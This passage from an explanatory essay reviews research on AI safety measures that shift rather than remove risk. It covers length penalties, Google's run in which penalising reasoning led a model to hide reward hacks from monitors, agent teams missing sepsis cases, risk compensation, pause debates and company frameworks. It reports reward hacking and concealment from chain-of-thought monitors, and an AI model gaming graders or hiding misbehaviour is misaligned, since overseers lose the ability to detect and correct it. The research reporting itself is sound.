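Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and the length of answers would have thought the penalty had worked.

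Training without the penalty did not affect stated confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes. The experiment therefore shows one fault replacing another. But the name "substitution" draws attention to the four-percentage-point rise in stated confidence rather than the larger change, a 15-point fall in trivia accuracy.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to the length penalty, which discourages hedging because phrases such as "I'm not certain" use tokens. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain this way. The model may have had less room to work towards an answer, in which case brevity directly caused the drop, and it would have happened even if the model's confidence had stayed the same. Either way, users get fewer correct answers and less warning about the wrong ones.

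The same team also examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers, according to other users, were in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the post, answers that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter on average than those that did not, so a penalty on length might favour flattery. In the Llama experiment, however, the model's tendency to abandon its answers under pressure did not clearly change. When two features occur together, training can replace one fault with another, but it does not always do so.

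The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so it cannot show how common harmful substitution is or whether it is as severe in the largest models.

### Why do ordinary tests miss the new fault?

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of answers collected beforehand. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on such a set can reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

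A standard correction estimates how many points the reward model gives for length on the test answers, then subtracts them. The corrected score no longer depends on length in those answers, so a check for length bias on them will pass. But during training the model writes new answers, in which length may relate differently to confidence and quality.

The proof uses a simple case with three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The original reward adds up all three, and the corrected reward leaves out length. Only quality really matters. The features are unrelated to each other in the test answers, but they may be related in the answers of the model that the developer is about to train. If they follow bell curves of equal width, and confidence and quality are unrelated to each other, removing the reward for length has these effects:

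Change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) ÷ β

Change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) ÷ β

When a model stops gaining points for length, the quality of its answers falls if its longer answers were better and rises if they were mostly padding. The table gives the results for four starting models when β is 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
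|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Only the starting model differs between rows. The reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same, so the test scores are too.

In the row for harmful substitution, confidence falls. Most people would not say that a fault had moved to confidence when the model became less confident, but the definition counts any change in another spurious feature. The problem is more with the label than with the proof, because if the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the argument would still hold. A negative correlation also fits the Llama experiment better, since answers with more hedging are longer.

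The theorem shows that fixed tests can miss failures, but it doesn't show that such failures are frequent. It also relies on the test answers being unlike those of the starting model. If they come from that model, a tester who knows β can estimate the outcome of training in advance by giving more weight to the answers that training will make more likely. The estimate is poor when training leads to answers that the starting model almost never wrote.

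### Do published corrections fail in this way?

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published methods of removing length bias on five reward models. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers to each question and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This takes little compute and shows what kinds of answer a reward model would encourage.

The first method, by Huang and colleagues, nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length across all the answers to one set of general questions, reducing its average strength from 0.316 to 0.037. But a language model chooses between answers to the same question, and within each question the method overcorrected. The four most advanced reward models now gave lower scores to longer answers, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before the correction. On a set of school mathematics problems,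 by contrast, all five reward models gave higher scores to longer answers, and the four advanced ones did so more strongly than before.

The effect on quality was mixed. On the general questions, the share of answers that beat a comparison model's fell in two cases and rose in two others. Mathematical accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points in one case. The second method, which Fein and Lamparth helped develop, still improved quality with four of the five reward models. These results support the warning about fixed tests, but they don't suggest that corrections usually do harm.

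Choosing a reward model by its test score can lead to a weaker language model, even when nobody has corrected the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest score on RewardBench, a widely used test, produced the weakest language model.

### What would show that a correction worked?

The remedy is to train one model with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then compare their answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the changes in average quality and in the average of each spurious feature are enough to identify which of the six outcomes in the table occurred. Best-of-N selection or a short training run can replace full training. The researchers recommend using at least two starting models from different families and tracking at least length, confidence and flattery.

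The proof assumes that the developer can measure real quality, which is what the reward model was supposed to do. In practice, developers need a stand-in, such as accuracy on factual questions, which will miss some of what users care about. The comparison also covers only the features that someone thought to track. Averages can hide changes too. If a model became more confident when wrong and less confident when right, its average confidence could stay the same.

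Lamparth and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence in 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none had reported enough of it. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these came from the new tests. Another 12 measured the trained model's answers and reported an improvement, but did not track enough other features to rule out a new fault. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the quality of the trained model's answers. None of the 30 measured how confident the trained model's answers were, even though length penalties are likely to change this.

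Many of these corrections may have worked. The survey found missing evidence of success, and in most cases that is not evidence of failure.

### What happened when Google penalised a model's reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before answering. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to look for misbehaviour such as reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to write a working program may instead write one that recognises the tests and prints the expected results.

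*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident in which a penalty for such shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures, which come from a small training run that was not part of any product.

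During the run, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, but anyone who relied on its reasoning would have thought the problem was going away, because words related to hacking became 61% less frequent there. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Openly discussed hacks may have fallen by only about 10%, not 61%. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because signs of hacking are not a count of hacks. But at the end of training, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks, apparently using fewer of the words that researchers were counting.

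Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model write less about its hacks. The evidence that the penalty caused more hacking is weaker, since a model may find more shortcuts as training continues, regardless of what the grader can see.

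Google's account therefore shows a shift from shortcuts that a monitor could read about to shortcuts that the monitor would have to find in the work itself. The evidence comes from one small run that Google analysed itself, so the size of the effect may differ in other models. The shift matters even if the total number of shortcuts stayed the same, because a hidden shortcut can do more damage before anyone corrects it.

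### Why would a penalty teach concealment?

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that training will favour breaking a rule whenever that yields more reward on average, after penalties, than following it.

Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns 4 points on average and a shortcut earns 10, but the model loses 20 points if the grader notices the shortcut. If the model writes about the shortcut, the grader notices 90% of the time, and the shortcut averages −8 points. If the model doesn't mention it, the grader notices 20% of the time, and the shortcut averages 6. Training will favour the silent shortcut over honest work. To reverse this, the developer would have to detect more than 30% of silent shortcuts or increase the penalty.

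The strength of the pressure also seems to matter. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that light pressure on the written reasoning could make models both more capable and better behaved. Under strong pressure, they still misbehaved but hid their intentions.

This may help explain why similar accidents elsewhere had less obvious effects. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI reports that graders had seen the reasoning of some of its recent models during training. The company found no clear loss in monitors' ability to use that reasoning, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the analysis and mostly agreed with it in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

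Redwood also notes that Anthropic made the same mistake with several models, including Mythos. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood warns that such accidents can make a model look better behaved than it is. Developers may miss misbehaviour, or see it and wrongly conclude that the model did not intend it. A later model that learns from the first one's reasoning could also learn the same concealment.

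Google, like OpenAI, aims not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, but that may not be enough to keep the reasoning honest. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* argues that penalising the final answer can also affect the reasoning. Because the model writes its reasoning first, harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, and training reinforces both.

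### Do safety instructions make groups of agents behave worse?

A fault can also move from what a single model says to how several models behave together. Fukui argues that safety measures tend to move risk out of sight, and cites a 1975 study by Peltzman that linked compulsory seat belts to more aggressive driving, which offset some of the belts' benefit. The AI equivalent would be a group of agents that talk politely about everyone's wellbeing while silencing anyone who disagrees.

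Fukui tested this with 1,584 simulations across four preregistered studies. Preregistration makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results. In the first study, Fukui varied how many of the ten agents in a group had instructions to behave safely and measured "collective pathology" with a composite index.

| Study | Simulations | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| English and Japanese | 150 | More agents with safety instructions lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English and raised it by 0.77 in Japanese |
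| 16 languages | 1,174 | The index fell in eight languages, and rose or showed no effect in the other eight |
| Telling agents to think as individuals | 180 | These agents became the main source of the pathology |
| Three families of models | 80 | The benefit in English appeared in all three, but the harm in Japanese depended on the model |

The benefit in English was more than twice as large as the harm in Japanese and is much less likely to be due to chance. If the instructions had no effect in Japanese, a difference as large as the one Fukui found would turn up in about one in 26 such studies. The result for 16 languages is also less striking than it sounds, because the eight languages without a benefit include some where the instructions had no effect.

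Fukui suggests that culture explains part of the pattern, because the index tended to rise more in languages from societies that more readily accept hierarchy. But this relationship accounts for only about 22% of the variation between languages, and with just 16 languages it could be due to chance.

A composite index combines different kinds of behaviour in one number, so it is hard to know what a rise means. Fukui is concerned with behaviour such as suppressing dissent, crossing other agents' boundaries and withdrawing from real engagement. If a group became less abusive but more withdrawn, its score could rise or fall depending on the weight given to each behaviour. Comparing languages is also difficult because indirect disagreement is ordinary good manners in Japanese, and a measure that treated it as suppressed dissent would exaggerate the harm. Manners alone would raise the score with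 or without safety instructions, but the instructions might also make the agents more polite, which would raise it further.

Fukui put the safety instructions in the agents' prompts, the text a model receives before it starts work. Fukui did not train the models to behave differently, so the experiments cannot show that training against one fault produces another. They are still relevant to companies that use prompts to control their products. Fukui concludes that prompts cannot overcome the influence of a language, but tried only one kind of remedy in the third study, and a different instruction might have worked.

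The last study does the most to weaken the claim about Japanese. If the same instructions do harm in one model and not in another, the harm must depend on the model as well as the language, perhaps on the text the model learned from or its earlier safety training. The study also divided only eighty simulations between languages and models, so it could have missed a smaller effect in the models that seemed unaffected.

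In the second study, a separate measure that Fukui calls "internal dissociation" rose in 15 of the 16 languages. The measure is named after the gap between words and conduct in therapy patients, and it comes closer to hidden risk than the composite index does. But a shift would require openly harmful behaviour to fall while less visible harm rose in the same groups, and the headline results do not show both changes together. Fukui's experiments therefore only suggest a shift, whereas the length penalty and Google's training run each show one fault falling as another grows.

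## Do safety measures postpone risk or weaken other protections?

A safety measure can do harm even when the model behaves as its developer intended, because people respond to feeling protected. They may check a chatbot's answers less carefully or leave the checking to somebody else. A company that has avoided small accidents may build a more dangerous system. Researchers have run experiments on reliance and shared checking, but the claim that safety measures postpone a worse disaster rests on arguments and mathematical models.

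### Do people take more risks when they feel protected?

Risk compensation is the tendency to behave less carefully after gaining some protection. Peltzman's 1975 study of seat belts treated it as a rational choice. If a belt makes a crash less harmful to the driver, some drivers will choose to drive faster. In 1982 Wilde proposed that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour to stay near it. Taken literally, Wilde's theory implies that seat belts cannot make drivers safer for long, while Peltzman's allows that faster driving may offset only part of the benefit.

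Later research does not support a general law of risk compensation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises Hedlund's 2000 review, which found that compensation occurs in some settings but not others. It depends on whether people can see the measure, how much they think it helps, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a 2004 study by Cohen and Dehejia, who found strong evidence that car insurance leads to moral hazard, in which people take more risks because somebody else bears the cost. But insurance protects drivers' savings rather than their bodies, so this finding is weak evidence about seat belts.

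By Hedlund's criteria, many AI safeguards should cause little risk compensation, because users cannot see a training penalty and rarely notice a filter until it blocks something. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of people using AI agents, found that only 24% noticed the security disclaimer at the start.

Developers meet all of Hedlund's conditions, since they know about every safeguard, control what they build and can profit from moving faster. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of human extinction, because selfish actors would take bigger gambles than humanity should. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI agents whose mistakes are easy to undo, since the developer gains from careless shortcuts while others must constantly repair them. Both works offer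 reasoning rather than measurements of how developers behave.

Even when people compensate for a safeguard by taking less care, they may not cancel its whole benefit. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers contain a dangerous error, and a nurse checks 80% of answers and catches every error in them. Four errors per 1,000 answers get through. A new safeguard halves the chatbot's error rate to 1%. If the nurse now checks 70% of answers, three errors per 1,000 get through, so the safeguard still helps. It does net harm only if the nurse checks fewer than 60%.

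### Do visible AI safeguards make people rely on AI more?

The clearest evidence comes from a study of labels on AI-generated images. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people social media posts that made true or false claims, some with AI-generated images and some with human-made ones. One group saw no labels, a second saw every AI image labelled "AI-Generated", and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

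The labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI images. Participants judged these claims correctly 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But people in the groups with labels were more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images and to reject true claims that came with AI images. Their overall ability to tell true from false fell from 0.47 to 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no ability. That drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, but the increased belief in false claims with human-made images is clearer.

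The label describes how somebody made the image, not whether the claim is true. People seem to have treated a missing label as a sign that a post was reliable. Earlier research on fact-checking warnings found the same "implied truth effect", and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. A tool that flags some of a chatbot's errors could likewise make the errors it misses more convincing.

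A system that sometimes declines to give advice may also seem more trustworthy when it does give it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people making financial decisions. In one condition, the AI always gave advice. In the other, the researchers told participants that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, but it withheld advice on two randomly chosen tasks.

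Among participants who rated themselves as financially skilled, 53.3% switched to the AI's recommendation on later tasks with the selective AI, compared with 38.2% with the other AI. Among the rest, the share was slightly lower with the selective AI (68.1% against 73.4%), but this difference could be chance. The self-rated skilled group therefore relied more on the selective AI, even though its advice was no more accurate. This did them no harm because the advice was always correct. The researchers attribute the change mainly to having less advice to weigh up. The experiment does not show what would happen if the AI were sometimes wrong.

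*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people with high trust in an AI assistant followed more of its bad advice, while people with low trust rejected more of its good advice. A safeguard that raises trust could therefore help a sceptical expert but harm a credulous beginner.

Warnings often achieve little, but they do not appear to create a false sense of security. In an experiment with 2,610 people, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that telling users a chatbot was prone to flattery slightly lowered their trust in it but had limited effect on how much its advice swayed them. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues gave 45 people a browser tool that flags problems in chatbots' answers. After two weeks, nearly all said they were more aware of the risks, but their behavior did not necessarily change.

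The information a safeguard gives users seems to affect how much they rely on wrong answers. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which adding explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Citing sources, which makes an answer easier to check, was associated with less reliance on wrong ones. But giving people a chance to check is not enough. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who tried a research assistant with compulsory checkpoints still reported high trust in its unchecked summaries, though the checkpoints did not necessarily cause that trust.

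### Do agents check less when they share the work?

When several people could catch a problem, each may leave it to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. It can make two layers of protection weaker than one. If two independent checkers each miss 20% of errors, only 4% get past both. If each relaxes because of the other and misses half, 25% get through, more than the 20% that one careful checker would miss alone.

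In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in teams of AI agents. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The results therefore show which goal the agents sacrificed.

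In some runs, a single agent did the whole job, while in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, or 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, but five or less for two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from its model's capability or its results on a different task.

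To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team in the sepsis task, averaged across models, and how much of that improvement remained after accounting for these three behaviours.

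| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Remaining after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (may be chance) | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears after accounting for these behaviours, which suggests that teams did worse because they checked and repaired less. Teams tested and fixed more when one of the eight programmers served as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and authorised to change any part of it. The document, in which the manager set out safety requirements before dividing up the work, seems to have helped instead by making each agent more cautious in its own part. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy,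 although teams using Opus 4.6 still scored eight points below a single agent on the news task.

The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. The model that reviewed the records had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased it toward finding carelessness in the bad runs, though it had to support each finding with a quotation. The explanation also fits the news task less well, and the evidence comes only from agents using Claude models.

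These results suggest that dividing up the work weakens checking, which is different from one safeguard weakening another. The study's closest test of whether one safeguard weakens another is code review. Approval by a partner, other programmers or the manager did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. An extra layer of checking may therefore add little, but this does not show that it made the programmers more careless. A company that adds a reviewer should also name someone responsible for the finished system.

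### Does preventing small failures lead to a worse one?

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne base their argument about the rock climber, whose chalk only leads to a higher fall, on four premises:

1. An AI system will eventually fail badly, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful the system is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
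3. With safety measures, the system will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, people should not adopt the safety measures. The argument is based on expected damage, so it does not require certainty about how bad each failure will be. It does not apply to most ordinary precautions. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not make the scalpel more dangerous later.

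The argument depends largely on the first premise. Suppose a system without a safeguard fails early and does 10 units of damage, while the same system with the safeguard fails later and does 40. If failure is certain, the safeguard is a mistake. But if the safeguard has more than a 75% chance of preventing the failure altogether, the expected damage falls below 10 and the safeguard is worth having.

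The third premise does not hold for every safety measure. A filter that makes a chatbot safe enough to sell may help fund a more powerful model, whose failures could do more harm. A limit on how powerful the next model can be would tend to limit that harm.

### Can safety improve fast enough?

One reply is that failure is avoidable because safety will improve along with capability. Suppose the chance of failure is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that. The chance that the system ever fails is only about 19%, even though no year is perfectly safe. If the chance stayed at 10% a year, failure would eventually be certain. Human fallibility alone therefore doesn't establish the first premise.

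But safety has to improve faster than the potential damage grows, at least until that damage reaches a limit. If the damage from a failure doubles each year while its probability halves, each year adds nearly as much expected damage as the last, and the total keeps growing. *AI Safety* doubts that the damage has a limit, since an AI could do something worse than kill everybody.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne also doubt that safety can win this race, because it depends on fallible people and devices, it requires precision that destruction does not, and even a brief lapse could be disastrous once systems are powerful enough. These are good reasons to expect imperfect safety, but the outcome depends on how fast the chance of failure can fall, which they do not establish.

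Another reply is that people can learn from a failure and make later ones less harmful. *AI Safety* argues that if a safeguard makes one climb worse, it will make every later climb worse too. This assumes the climbs are alike, but learning from one is meant to make the next one different.

Judging a safeguard by the first failure alone can also be misleading. *AI Safety* considers a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, where only the village can be saved. Saving it spares 2,000 lives, even though the first successful attack is then fifteen times as deadly. The paper accepts that the right choice in such cases is complicated. It adds that AI that seems safe may attract more investment and so bring a catastrophe sooner.

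Extra time may also be valuable because researchers can use it for safety work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab moving from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Gan takes the main figures, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the chance falls to 2% if the lab first spends a year on safety research, then develops at its usual pace while putting its spare computing power into more safety research. If safety research is about 30% less productive than Gan's main estimate, the chance falls to 8%.

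But if safety research achieves nothing, some ways of slowing down increase the risk, because dangerous systems are in use for longer. In that case, one rule that extends development from 18 months to 30 raises the modeled chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces this kind of risk, so the model can show what would make the extra time useful but not whether it will be. No measurements support the premises of the argument in *AI Safety* either. The argument is a good reason to ask whether a safeguard will encourage a company to build something more dangerous, but not to reject safeguards in general.

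### Does a pause make later progress more abrupt?

In 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development deliberately, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. A common objection is that chips would keep piling up during a pause, leaving developers with far more computing power than they needed to resume. With this surplus, known as a compute overhang, they would then advance very quickly.

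Gan's model supports the claim about speed. It assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. A lab that pauses for a year therefore restarts with four times as much computing power and advances twice as fast as it would have from the same point without the pause.

Whether this is more dangerous depends on the source of the risk. Gan separates the risk of using a powerful system, which grows with time, from the risk of each advance to a stronger one. Faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. Even if researchers learn nothing during it, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 increases that chance, because the lab then spends a year with a much more dangerous system.

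This result assumes that doubling the speed of progress doubles the monthly risk from advancing. The lab then faces twice the monthly risk for half as long, so the risk of each advance stays the same. If doubling the speed quadrupled the monthly risk, perhaps because people had no time to test each model, every advance would be twice as dangerous. The case against a pause holds only if something like this is true and the extra danger outweighs whatever researchers learned during the pause. No pause of this kind has happened, so there is no direct evidence.

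Growing computing power can also undermine the pause itself. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), two countries stop advancing their AI, but either could cheat. At first, the lagging country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After 24 months, it would need only 5.74, even though the capability gap is unchanged. This gives the leader less time to detect cheating and respond, so both countries have to spend more on monitoring. In the main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, still far short of the five-year pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China.

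These dates depend on Gan's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible. An agreement that also limited the supply of new chips would slow the growth of the overhang and leave more time to detect cheating. Many developers could still gather just below the permitted limit, ready to race when it is lifted, which is another problem that *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* mentions.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) finds that under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop very capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He considers only the interests of people alive now, many of whom would die during a long delay. But he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

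### Which safety measures are hard to undo?

Most everyday safety measures do not lock a company in the way the desalination plant locked in Melbourne. A company can remove filters, prompts and warning labels. It can also undo a training penalty, though that takes longer because it has to retrain the model.

The habits people form around a safeguard can outlast it. A hospital that trusts a filtered chatbot may cut the staff who check its answers, and would have to hire and train replacements if the filter proved unreliable. One of the 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that overreliance on AI grows quietly and becomes extremely difficult to reverse once institutions depend on it. This is one person's judgement, but it is consistent with path dependency.

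International agreements are the safety measures most like large infrastructure. Plan A would need inspectors to count chips and audit data centres, and would allow training only in audited facilities. Governments would have funded the institutions that do this work and given them authority, which could make them hard to dismantle. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* lists permanent abandonment of superintelligence among the ways Bostrom thinks a pause could go wrong, though anyone who believes superintelligence should never exist would count that as a success.

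Making a pause somewhat hard to reverse is useful, because a country has little reason to trust a rival's promise to pause if the rival can quietly break it the next day. But the agreement in Gan's model also relies on each country being able to restart development if the other cheats, so it would fail if a pause were irreversible.

Governments can avoid premature commitments by preparing for a measure without adopting it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well if they need to. IFP, an American think tank, similarly proposes that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying restraint. But waiting can also close off options. If a company publishes a dangerous model's weights before the government is ready to act, no later rule can recall them.

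## Should a developer relax a safeguard because a rival offers the same capability?

A developer may wonder what its own safeguards still achieve once a rival has published a capable model. If a fraudster can get equally good help elsewhere within a minute, a refusal does not protect the victim. The safeguard still costs the developer money and turns away legitimate users, who may switch to the rival. A careful company that keeps losing customers this way will have less to spend on safety research and less influence over laws and industry standards. In that case, relaxing the safeguard would harm nobody and might stop less careful companies from taking over the market.

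Safeguards can be a heavy burden on a developer. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring of OpenAI's most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing power they need. Pausing development is a heavier burden still. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would "set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. American labs and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

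### What is marginal risk?

The argument for relaxing a safeguard depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines this for open-weight models as how much they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. If a model explains how to pick a lock no better than a library book does, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if burglaries are common.

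Earlier studies of open models had each examined different parts of the problem, so Kapoor and colleagues developed a method they hoped would make disputes more productive. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps: specifying the threat, assessing the existing risk, assessing the existing defences, presenting evidence of the added risk, judging how hard that risk would be to defend against, and stating assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found weak evidence of added risk for several kinds of misuse, but expected this to change as models and defences improved.

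How much risk a model adds depends on the baseline. A company can compare its model with what people could do without AI, with the models of an earlier year, with its own previous model or with a competitor's. To decide whether a model is dangerous, companies often use a fixed baseline, which a rival's release does not change. For example, OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares the help a model gives with that of tools available in 2021, and Google compares its models with a world without generative AI.

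A risk baseline that includes competitors' latest models rises with every release. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 1% a year, and each company may release a model if it raises that chance by no more than a tenth over the level its rivals have already created. Each release adds little risk, but ten releases at that limit raise the chance to about 2.6% a year. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call this the "boiling frog" dynamic.

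### What do the companies' safety frameworks allow?

A safety framework is a company's published policy for managing the most severe risks from its models. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published one, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly.

The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. It covers the case where another developer builds or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area, but only under these conditions:

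- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. That rule has no exception based on what competitors do, but the clause on adjusting safeguards also covers Critical models, so OpenAI could perhaps use it to accept weaker safeguards.

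In August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Constantin reports that the company paused training for about two weeks, put its largest training run on hold and announced that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Four weeks later, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new practices, and it does not appear to have published a replacement since.

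Google takes competitors into account more routinely. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026), staff who assess the risk of misuse may consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are. If other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google regards the added risk of releasing its own as probably low. It may also lower its recommended security for a model's weights if the model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not make either adjustment conditional on a public announcement. The framework's main text has no rule about pausing when competitors do not, although Google says some of its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

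Anthropic has changed its position the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause if it could not establish adequate protections before its models reached the next level of capability. In October 2024, according to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic added a clause that let it lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy, replacing both the commitment and the clause. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

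The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its commitments to delay apply to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
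| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close and has weak protections | Nothing specific, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases its commitments do not cover |

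The argument for relaxing safeguards is most tempting in the situation in the last row, and Anthropic has set some procedural limits for it. If the company believes the industry is creating a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must compare its capabilities and protections with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. Anthropic also plans to keep its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are, whatever its competitors do.

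### How could standards fall together?

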